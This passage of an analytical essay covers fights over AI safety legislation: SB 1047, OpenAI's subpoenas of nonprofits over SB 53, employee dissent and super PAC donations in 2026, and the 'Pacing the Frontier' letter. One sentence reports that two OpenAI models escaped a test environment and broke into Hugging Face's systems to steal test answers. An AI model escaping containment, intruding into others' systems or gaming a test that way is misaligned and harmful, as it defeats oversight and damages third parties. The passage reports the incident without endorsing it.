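Andreessen Horowitz had put the point more carefully in at least one place. In *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, a page based on a podcast interview, the firm warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new office could mean jail for perjury. That is close to what the bill provided, though a reader might not realise that an honest error would not lead to jail.

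In its 2 August reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) also accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the certificate required judgements rather than plain facts. An executive would have to swear to the size of the harms that a model might reasonably cause, and to the risk that the company's precautions would fail. The firm argued that executives would worry about leaving out some remote disaster, lawyers would tell them to list everything, and regulators would learn very little from the certificates.

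This is a reasonable argument against a criminal penalty, but it doesn't make Y Combinator's claim correct, because an executive who overlooks a danger has not lied about it. Brookings also distinguished whether criminal liability was wise from what the bill provided, and mentioned a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

The legislature's final amendments removed the penalty of perjury, the basis for the jail claim, before the employees wrote to Newsom in September. The amended bill relied instead on the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government.

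The claim probably frightened some founders and engineers, as Wiener complained, but it isn't evidence that anyone suppressed dissent. An engineer who turned against the bill for fear of prison would have been misled about the law, which is bad for the debate, but not penalised for holding an opinion.

### Objections to the bill itself

Some of the opposition was serious. Kohler and Klaus (2024) observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill exposed divisions within the AI community. Researchers of similar standing took opposite sides. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, supported the bill. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain AI research team, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

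Open models were the hardest case because anyone can download and change them, and the developer can't switch off the copies. Li wrote that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source work. Wiener answered that the requirement had never applied to copies outside a developer's control, and that he had amended the bill in June to make this clear. Brookings found the June wording ambiguous because one part limited the requirement to modified or copied models that the developer controlled, while another applied it to "a covered model" with no such limit. The final amendments fixed the inconsistency.

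Liability remained a problem. Someone determined can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, according to Brookings, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous one was careless in itself. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models if they feared being blamed for everything strangers did with them. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched, added that startups would then have to rely on proprietary systems. Brookings answered that existing law may already hold developers to a similar standard of care.

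*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports a narrower objection from Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source company Hugging Face. He agreed with the aim of making developers accountable, but pointed out that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers might also train models large enough to fall under the bill. Those models help scientists and regulators understand the technology.

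On liability more generally, a16z complained that the attorney general could seek 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, and could ask a court to order the model shut down or deleted. It said startups that had built products on the model would then suddenly lose it. Wiener had argued that the bill added little liability, because anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer, and the attorney general could sue under the bill only if a developer had neglected safety and a catastrophe followed.

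He overstated this. According to Brookings, earlier versions let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The legislature later removed that power at Anthropic's request, which Brookings thought significantly weakened the bill. Both supporters and opponents thus misstated how strict the bill was.

The argument over cost depended on who would have to comply, since the $100 million threshold excluded almost all startups and academics. Andreessen Horowitz replied that some young AI companies had already raised more than that to train their models, and that auditors had no agreed standards to apply. It also claimed that the bill covered anyone who modified a large model, regardless of cost. Brookings called this a misreading, and the final version covered modified models only if the modification cost more than $10 million.

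Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, raised a different objection. In a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, she warned that companies might not release models in California at all, as Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced systems in Europe. Saunders and Kokotajlo did not address this. A law that applies to companies wherever they are based removes the incentive to move away, but a company can still withhold a product from one state.

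### Attacks on motive

Each of those objections addressed what the bill would do. Other arguments were about the people who supported or opposed it.

Opponents often described supporters of the bill as "doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity, or as agents of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and focuses partly on threats to human survival. According to Goldman, when someone posted a list of groups that backed SB 1047 and had ties to the movement, Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things". He dismissed the groups for their ties to the movement and answered none of their arguments, but they were advocacy groups, not employees of AI companies.

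Ng, Li and LeCun made a more substantial version of the point. As Goldman summarises their view, researchers with funding tied to effective altruism focus too heavily on distant dangers, which leads to laws that punish model developers when the real problem is how people use models. The remark about funding is about the researchers themselves, but the rest is an argument about what the law should regulate, and a supporter of the bill could answer it.

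Some critics accused the legislators and campaigners who wrote SB 1047 of malice. From the New World's *Bloomers 5 SB 1047 support update*, a newsletter from opponents, said the bill would "intentionally destroy" startups and open-source AI, but it offered no evidence of such intent.

The conflict-of-interest charge against Dan Hendrycks also targeted him personally, though he was not an employee disagreeing with his employer. Goldman noted another tie, that his nonprofit received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism. Hendrycks questioned motives too, telling Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

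Supporters of the bill used the same tactic against Li. Lovely accused her of "parroting" Andreessen Horowitz's talking points in Fortune, and noted that the magazine had not told readers about the firm's investment in her startup, which it should have done. Lovely also answered her argument by citing Wiener's amendment to the shutdown rule. But Brookings later found real ambiguity in that rule, so Li had a point regardless of who had funded her company. She was not an employee at odds with a frontier developer, and the accusation did not shut her out of the debate, as Newsom named her to a board advising the state on AI on the day of the veto.

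Writers also questioned the motives of politicians who opposed the bill. Lovely reported that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and venture capitalists, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Astral Codex Ten speculated that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed the bill because of her investments or her daughter's political prospects. The donations are relevant to how a voter judges Lofgren, and the theories about Pelosi were guesses, but neither was a response to any criticism of the bill.

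Financial interests were relevant to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator's claim that they were defending small companies against AI giants that wanted to use regulation to protect their lead. Transformer pointed out that both firms owned stakes in OpenAI, and that no big technology company had publicly supported the bill. Andreessen Horowitz could point to its investments in nearly a hundred AI firms, many of them small, but readers had good reason to doubt that it spoke only for startups.

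None of these attacks targeted an employee for breaking with an employer. Only one exchange about motives involved such a break, and in it Saunders and Kokotajlo made the accusation against OpenAI. An engineer at Meta or Google might still have seen the scrutiny of Hendrycks's finances and decided to keep quiet about the bill. That would be a chilling effect, but no one from those companies has described making that choice over SB 1047.

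## Subpoenas and charges of hidden funding in the 2025 dispute over SB 53

During the fight over SB 1047, people argued about each other's funding in newspapers and on social media. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, asking about their funding. One of them, Encode, was campaigning for SB 53, and OpenAI demanded all its documents about the bill.

### How a lawsuit with Elon Musk reached outside groups

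Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June and sued again in federal court in August. He argues that OpenAI broke its founding commitment to benefit humanity by putting business interests first. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2025 it was planning to restructure so that its commercial arm could raise money more easily. Musk asked the court to stop the plan. In February 2025 he also led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

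OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims on 9 April, accusing Musk of "a campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation". It cited his attacks on social media, a demand for company records, repeated lawsuits and the takeover offer, which it called a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. Its legal claims were unfair competition and interference with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. In August a judge let the counterclaims proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

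The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to question outsiders. During discovery, the stage before an American trial when each side gathers evidence, either side can demand evidence relevant to a claim or defence, including by subpoena from people outside the case. Proof that Musk was secretly paying groups to attack OpenAI would have supported the harassment claim. OpenAI was looking for such proof even though its counterclaims did not accuse him of working through advocacy groups.

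The subpoenas also mentioned Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI had told the court that Musk approached Zuckerberg about the takeover offer, according to Fortune (2025). The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025) reports that, by OpenAI's account, Zuckerberg did not join.

### What OpenAI demanded

Encode had three full-time employees in 2025. It had worked on SB 53, criticised OpenAI's restructuring, and filed an amicus brief (an outsider's advice to the court on a legal question) supporting some of Musk's arguments in his case.

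In early August OpenAI served two subpoenas, one to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The legislature was still considering SB 53, and Calvin did not tell the full story until 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he had not wanted a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits.

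OpenAI's Jason Kwon then published the list of nine requests, which the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprints. Five concerned links to Musk and, in some cases, to Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute. They asked, for example, whether Musk had helped to set up Encode, given it money or coordinated with it on an open letter to OpenAI. A sixth was about bids to buy OpenAI. The remaining three did not depend on any link to Musk:

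- the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and possible changes to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI"

Calvin said OpenAI was demanding his private texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The list does not mention those people, but a request for every communication about SB 53 would cover them. He conceded that if OpenAI had asked only about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk, it might have been acting in good faith. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it.

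Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, received similar demands on 19 August. His group had published a long critical report called The OpenAI Files and organised an open letter about the restructuring. OpenAI asked for all of the group's funding sources and all its documents about OpenAI's governance, but did not mention SB 53. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), Johnston suggested that Musk was not funding the group, noting that public tax filings showed it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

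Field names five more recipients: the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for all its documents on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. AB 501 might have blocked the restructuring. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, three days after Newsom signed SB 53 and too late to affect the bill. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had received a personal subpoena in August.

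OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, asking for everything it had on OpenAI's structure and governance. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said the foundation had met with OpenAI months earlier to ask about the company's restructuring, and had told its representatives then that the foundation had no relationship with Musk.

### What OpenAI said, and what the court did

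Kwon replied to Calvin on the day Calvin went public. He wrote that Encode, whose funding was not fully disclosed, had "quickly filed in support of Musk". He thought it strange for a safety group to take Musk's side, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether a commercial rival was working with Encode. He added that subpoenas were a routine way to gather facts and did not imply fault. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary had already said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

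He also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor to deliver the papers, that deputies often do this work part-time, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. The visit was probably less sinister than it sounded in Calvin's post, but that doesn't change what the papers demanded.

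Critics asked why a lawsuit about Musk required every document on a state bill. Kwon replied in a second post that asking for "all" documents was standard, and that lawyers for the two sides then negotiate the request down. He said the other groups had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, some of them soon after forming, and OpenAI had approached them to find out who funded them and whether they were coordinating.

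Kwon denied that any of this was about SB 53, which he said OpenAI "did not oppose". That is hard to reconcile with the company's letter to Newsom about the bill. According to Goldman, OpenAI urged California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Kwon noted in his post that OpenAI had signed the European code, so the change would probably have exempted the company from much of the law. He also wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who funded Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53", so by his own account the company did want information about the campaign for the bill.

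Someone who receives a subpoena in a federal case can object, and then doesn't have to hand over the documents unless a judge orders it. Encode objected and refused to produce anything. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says the lawyers on both sides had civil exchanges, in which Encode's counsel denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He added that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

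The court restricted a different set of OpenAI's demands. It had allowed the company to seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy it, but in August it said it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge then ruled that discovery about the offer, and about any part Meta and Zuckerberg had in it, must wait. Calvin cited the judge's criticism to support his position, and it does suggest that OpenAI was asking for too much. But no reported ruling decided whether Encode, The Midas Project or any other nonprofit had to comply with OpenAI's subpoenas.

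### Ordinary discovery or pressure on critics?

OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Musk was suing it and had tried to buy it, and Encode had entered the case on a point that helped him. Musk had also given $10 million to one of the subpoenaed groups, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015. He had publicly backed SB 1047, so the request to Legal Advocates about that bill had a thin link to the lawsuit, but no such link is known for SB 53.

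Even the broad request for donors might be defensible. A lawyer who suspected that Musk had sent money through an intermediary would want the whole list, because Musk's name would not appear on Encode's books.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, rejected the claim that this was normal practice. He pointed out that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to a lawsuit. Nonprofits often file them, and parties very rarely respond with subpoenas. Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case. Page also said that Encode's brief included information about its funding, and that Ekō, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates had filed no brief at all. He argued that the common factor was that these groups had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page disclosed that he was not neutral, since he had worked with several of them on an open letter.

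James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor with no declared stake in the dispute, told Field it was "really hard" to see how it would be relevant whether Musk had funded nonprofits to attack OpenAI, especially when the links looked so speculative. He thought the requests would have a chilling effect because a small group must pay lawyers whether it complies or fights. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover those costs.

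The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired lawyers who always use harsh tactics and then failed to supervise them, though he did not think this was much better. Zvi objected that Kwon had the chance to blame overzealous lawyers but defended the requests instead.

Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI sincerely believed in a hidden campaign. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, a company representative suggested that competitors were funding them and asked the funders to "reveal themselves". OpenAI also pursued Jeffrey Gardner, a New York tutor whose home belonged to a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and called him a "prop" to hide an opponent's identity. Gardner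 said the company was named after a street he used to live on and that he had no ties to Musk.

Kwon's claim that this was routine discovery does not explain the request about SB 53 well. OpenAI could have asked about Musk's role in the bill without asking for everything Encode had ever written about it, and it hardly needed a nonprofit's files to learn about its own governance. But an excessive request does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The company may have sincerely suspected Musk, on poor evidence, and also been content to cause its critics trouble.

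Several facts would help to separate the two readings:

- Who asked for the SB 53 request, and why. An instruction from OpenAI's lobbying staff would point strongly to pressure. Messages between a company and its lawyers are usually confidential, so the public may never see one.
- Whether OpenAI offered to narrow its demands. A company that only wanted to know about Musk's money could have accepted a sworn denial and dropped the rest. Johnston said he would gladly have answered that question. If Calvin is right that OpenAI ignored Encode's objection, it did not try very hard to get an answer, although the judge's criticism may have discouraged it.
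- Where any documents went. Evidence that OpenAI used in court against Musk would support its account. Evidence that reached its lobbyists would undermine it.

The harm to the groups is easier to establish than OpenAI's motive. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury critics in paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve its restructuring.

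The subpoenas did not silence Calvin or Johnston, and SB 53 became law. But some nonprofit leaders would speak to reporters that October only anonymously, because they feared retaliation against their groups. Their requests for anonymity don't show how many others shared that fear or whether anyone dropped a campaign.

None of the known subpoena recipients worked for a frontier developer, but the documents OpenAI wanted could have exposed employees. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, wrote that people who had talked to Encode probably included current and former OpenAI employees who would not want the company to read their messages. Encode handed over nothing, and Johnston avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted. No employee has publicly said that the subpoenas exposed them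 or led them to keep quiet.

### Joshua Achiam objects from inside

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas under his own name on 10 October 2025. Achiam, who had attacked the Right to Warn letter in 2024, shared Calvin's thread and wrote that this "doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

Achiam wrote in a personal capacity. He said his opinions on SB 53 were a separate matter and that this was not the time to give them, so he was objecting to how OpenAI treated its critics rather than to its position on the bill. He also said he considered whistleblower protections important, and he commended Calvin for speaking up.

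Achiam's argument started from the exit agreements, which he regarded as OpenAI's most serious crisis to date. He called Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" for standing up to the company over them, despite their many disagreements. Achiam had been reassured at the time because OpenAI recognised and corrected its mistake. He concluded that a company seeking great power has to earn trust, and can lose all of it by even seeming to target "the little guy".

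He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him on what was already public and had many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. He didn't want the company to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He wrote that a well-meaning organisation can come to use power dangerously through "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback", and he meant his post as pushback.

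Former colleagues sympathised with the complaint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, guessed that almost nobody there knew about such tactics and said they should. Helen Toner, a former board member who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Both had left OpenAI, so neither faced the risk that Achiam did. Zvi thought the risk was real and admired Achiam for taking it, but argued that it did not reflect badly on OpenAI, because most employers reasonably expect staff not to criticise them in public without permission.

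Kwon's two posts defended the subpoenas and did not mention Achiam. But in the first he wrote that OpenAI had told its staff they were free to give their views on regulation "even if they disagree with the company", as in the debate over SB 1047. He attached an earlier post showing that the company had told employees they could sign a petition for that bill. This is useful evidence about 2024. It is more specific than the company's usual praise for rigorous debate, and it fits the fact that no OpenAI employee who signed the letter to Newsom is known to have been punished.

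It is less clear that the permission covered Achiam. Accusing your employer of frightening people is different from disagreeing about a law, and Kwon promised nothing about such accusations. Achiam was a senior employee who had spent years at OpenAI and generally defended it, but he still thought the remark might end his career when he made it.

Achiam was not fired. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the mission alignment team and moved its few members to other teams. Achiam became the company's chief futurist. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

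No public evidence links this reorganisation to Achiam's remark. It came four months later, and he stayed at the company with a new title, which could be a promotion or a polite way of moving him aside. OpenAI had also broken up safety teams before, including the one responsible for controlling future systems, so it could have reorganised this one without any grudge against him. Achiam criticised OpenAI's conduct and expected that he might be punished for it, but public evidence so far doesn't show that he was.

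### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, the same month as Achiam's post, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, about his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks also blamed the company for the wave of state AI bills, which he said was hurting startups.

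Sacks's response was reputational, since he attacked the motive behind Clark's warning and not the warning itself. His suspicion had some basis, because Anthropic had supported SB 53, and a company that already publishes a safety framework gains something when the law makes its rivals publish one too. But the law's main duties fall on the largest developers, so it would be an odd way to hurt startups.

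In November, Sacks extended the charge to funders of AI safety work. According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that money from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had paid for more than warnings about the risks of AI. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that technology had "drastically improved human well-being", but that AI posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Sacks's suspicion of Moskovitz's money was similar to OpenAI's suspicion that its critics were taking Musk's. Readers might fairly want to know who funded the critics in both cases, but they would still have to decide whether the critics were right.

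Clark's position was very different from that of employees who have suffered for supporting regulation, though he is sometimes grouped with them. He spoke for his company's policy, had helped to shape it and could count on the company's support. A dissenter at Anthropic that autumn would have been an employee who agreed with Sacks. Sacks could not fire Clark or withhold his shares. A White House official can hurt a company through contracts or federal rules, and a public attack from one may make its leaders more careful, but that would be government pressure on an employer.

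## Donations, letters and internal messages in 2026: open dissent and its results

In August 2025, two months before David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a well-funded super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would follow Sacks's position on regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, was one of its largest backers. By the summer of 2026, some OpenAI researchers were openly funding the opposing side.

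### The super PAC and its campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future announced about $100 million in funding at its launch and promised to support friendly candidates in both parties. It heads a network that includes other super PACs and a nonprofit called Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. In 2025 the network ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future denies wanting to stop all regulation and says it supports federal rules but opposes policies that would stifle innovation.

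Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, pledged $50 million to the effort. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports, based on federal filings, that they had paid half by 30 June 2026. Their $25 million was about a third of the $75.8 million the main super PAC had raised. Most of the rest came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each.

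*OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), an analysis for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that the Brockmans gave $50 million to two super PAC networks. Half went to Leading the Future, the AI super PAC, and half to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump.

The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Fearn puts the network's spending against him at about $8.2 million, while Mission Local reports $6 million, all through an allied super PAC called Think Big. Groups that favour safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, but he narrowly lost the primary in June.

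The campaign targeted a politician, but it also mattered inside OpenAI. Staff who agreed with Bores could see that their company's president was paying to keep him out of Congress, and they had to guess whether the company shared its president's position.

### Complaints inside OpenAI

In the spring of 2026 some OpenAI employees complained to the company's global affairs team about its links to the super PAC. In May they met Chris Lehane, who leads that team, and pressed him to explain the connection. One employee told Transformer the meeting was tense. Staff also objected to some of OpenAI's own lobbying, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

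On 1 June, Jason Kwon showed employees a public statement before its release, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article based on internal Slack messages. The statement, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), said the company had given no money to super PACs or candidates. It said employees were free to take part in politics in a personal capacity, including by donating to or advising campaigns, but spoke only for themselves when they did. The same rule covered Brockman's support for Leading the Future. The statement added that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI, and that groups campaigning on AI should not disguise paid campaigns as ordinary public opinion, a practice known as astroturfing.

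The rule applies equally to the president and a junior researcher. Under it, Brockman could keep funding the super PAC, and OpenAI could not consistently object if researchers funded his opponents. The statement covers donations and political advice, but it contains no guarantee that nobody will suffer for them, and it does not mention employees who publicly criticise the company's own lobbying.

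Two researchers welcomed the statement under their own names. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), said he was happy with it and that "personally I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF", the super PAC Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain wrote that staff could now show congressional aides a post that criticised the super PAC's tactics. His remark suggests that the super PAC had been hindering employees' own conversations in Washington.

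The staff had good reason to ask about the company's links. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. People in AI policy circles believed he had chosen one of the super PAC's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say".

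OpenAI and Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never given the network money. OpenAI said that Lehane had no current role, and that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of lying about its part in creating the super PAC. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for the company's president. The public can't check, because Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

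The argument inside OpenAI continued on Slack, and Brockman sent staff a message on 11 June. Lovely credits the employees with forcing him to back down. If so, they changed the political conduct of one of the most powerful people at the company.

The filings don't show how much he gave up. According to Gizmodo, the Brockmans made their payments in 2025, before the complaints began. Filings to the end of June 2026 show no second instalment to the main super PAC. That is consistent with a retreat under pressure, but the couple had also paid nothing more in the months before the May meeting. Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars and continued to back candidates who opposed strict rules.

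The staff may deserve less credit, because OpenAI's own policy also changed that spring. The company dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill, endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, and suggested that SB 315, RAISE and SB 53 could set the standard for a federal law. By June, Brockman was therefore helping to pay for attacks on the legislator who wrote a law that his company praised, so he had reason to stop even if no employee had complained.

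The super PAC moved in the same direction. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its author. Transformer noted that these changes closely followed OpenAI's, but that OpenAI was not the network's only influence. Andreessen Horowitz still opposed state laws of this kind. Employees had complained before OpenAI changed its position and may have helped cause the change, but the order of events is the only public evidence that they did.

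### What employees gave

Federal campaigns and super PACs must publish the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, so any manager can look up an employee who dissents through such a donation.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on ways to reduce AI's harm to society, was the largest OpenAI donor on the side of regulation. He gave $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future, and another $200,000 to Dream NYC, which supported Bores. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable.

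Published donation totals for OpenAI's staff differ. The first column below shows early June figures from Transformer's tracker of election filings. Mission Local counted filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The July figures come from Fearn, who drew partly on Wired and Transformer.

| Recipient | Early June | To the end of June | July count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | none listed | $205,000 | more than $215,000 |
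| Dream NYC | none listed | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Alex Bores | $50,000 | $86,000 | in the total below |
| Scott Wiener | $53,050 | $93,000 | in the total below |
| Candidates together | $103,050 | $179,000 | about $220,000 |

Only two gifts to Guardrails had appeared in filings by the end of June: $200,000 from Cerón Uribe and $5,000 from Gabriel Wu, a researcher. Guardrails told Wired that Wolfe and Julie Steele, another alignment researcher, had given $5,000 each, and that at least three more current employees would appear in later filings. These additional gifts account for the seven donors and the higher total in July.

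The July candidate total is higher partly because it includes a third candidate, Manny Rutinel, whom Mission Local did not count. The total may also be affected by how Transformer assigns donors to companies, which is by the employer they list, according to its *About This Tracker*. Its OpenAI donors include Cullen O'Keefe, who was already a former employee in 2024, so a few of the people counted may have left.

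The tracker's most misleading figure is its headline total of $12.6 million in donations from OpenAI employees, because $12.5 million of that came from Brockman.

According to the July figures, OpenAI's staff had given roughly $635,000 to the two groups and three candidates, less than 1 per cent of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised. Of this staff money, at least $428,000, or about two-thirds, came from Cerón Uribe. The donations mattered more to Guardrails, which had raised only about $742,000 by the end of June. Over a quarter of that came from the two OpenAI researchers in its filings.

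The donors were less isolated than the comparison with Leading the Future suggests. In the Bores race, their side spent more than twice as much as the super PAC, largely with help from people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety rules, and five of his employees gave it a total of $2.2 million. Another 45 employees gave Bores $254,000 directly, according to Mission Local. By the end of March, Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

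These gifts show what Anthropic's staff want from Congress, but they aren't dissent, because the company's chief executive wanted the same candidates to win. A donation to Leading the Future by an Anthropic researcher would be a better test of the company's tolerance of dissent, but none of these accounts mentions one.

Google DeepMind's staff gave at least $320,000 to federal races over the same period. One software engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000 of that to Public First. Her employer had lobbied against SB 1047, and its contracts forbade staff to criticise the company. Donating to a safety group lets employees there show their politics without criticising their employer by name, so it may be one of the safer ways for them to act on their views.

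### A letter that the bosses signed too

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that later inspired the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The statement warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI progress.

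The request is modest and does not endorse a bill, take a side on whether federal law should override state law, or ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) calls the wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggests that unsettled US policy may explain it.

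The timing helped the letter. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that this alarmed many people inside and outside the companies.

The statement had 1,171 names in one early version and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed the request. OpenAI had subpoenaed Tyler Johnston's Midas Project a year earlier. Johnston told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was "striking" and a warning to take seriously.

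Researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI who signed were agreeing with management. Signing took more independence at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg was arguing the opposite. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed and commented that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk, also signed under their own names and titles.

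This is a clear example of senior staff publicly disagreeing with their chief executive on AI policy, but it is less informative about everyone else at Meta. A company would damage itself by punishing a famous scientist it hired to lead its research for a cautious statement, but an engineer several levels down has no such protection. Zhao's name may still have made it easier for junior colleagues to add theirs.

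The personal comments attached to the statement went further than its text. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that survival required companies to slow down together. His criticism applied equally to OpenAI and all its rivals, which probably made it easier to publish.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

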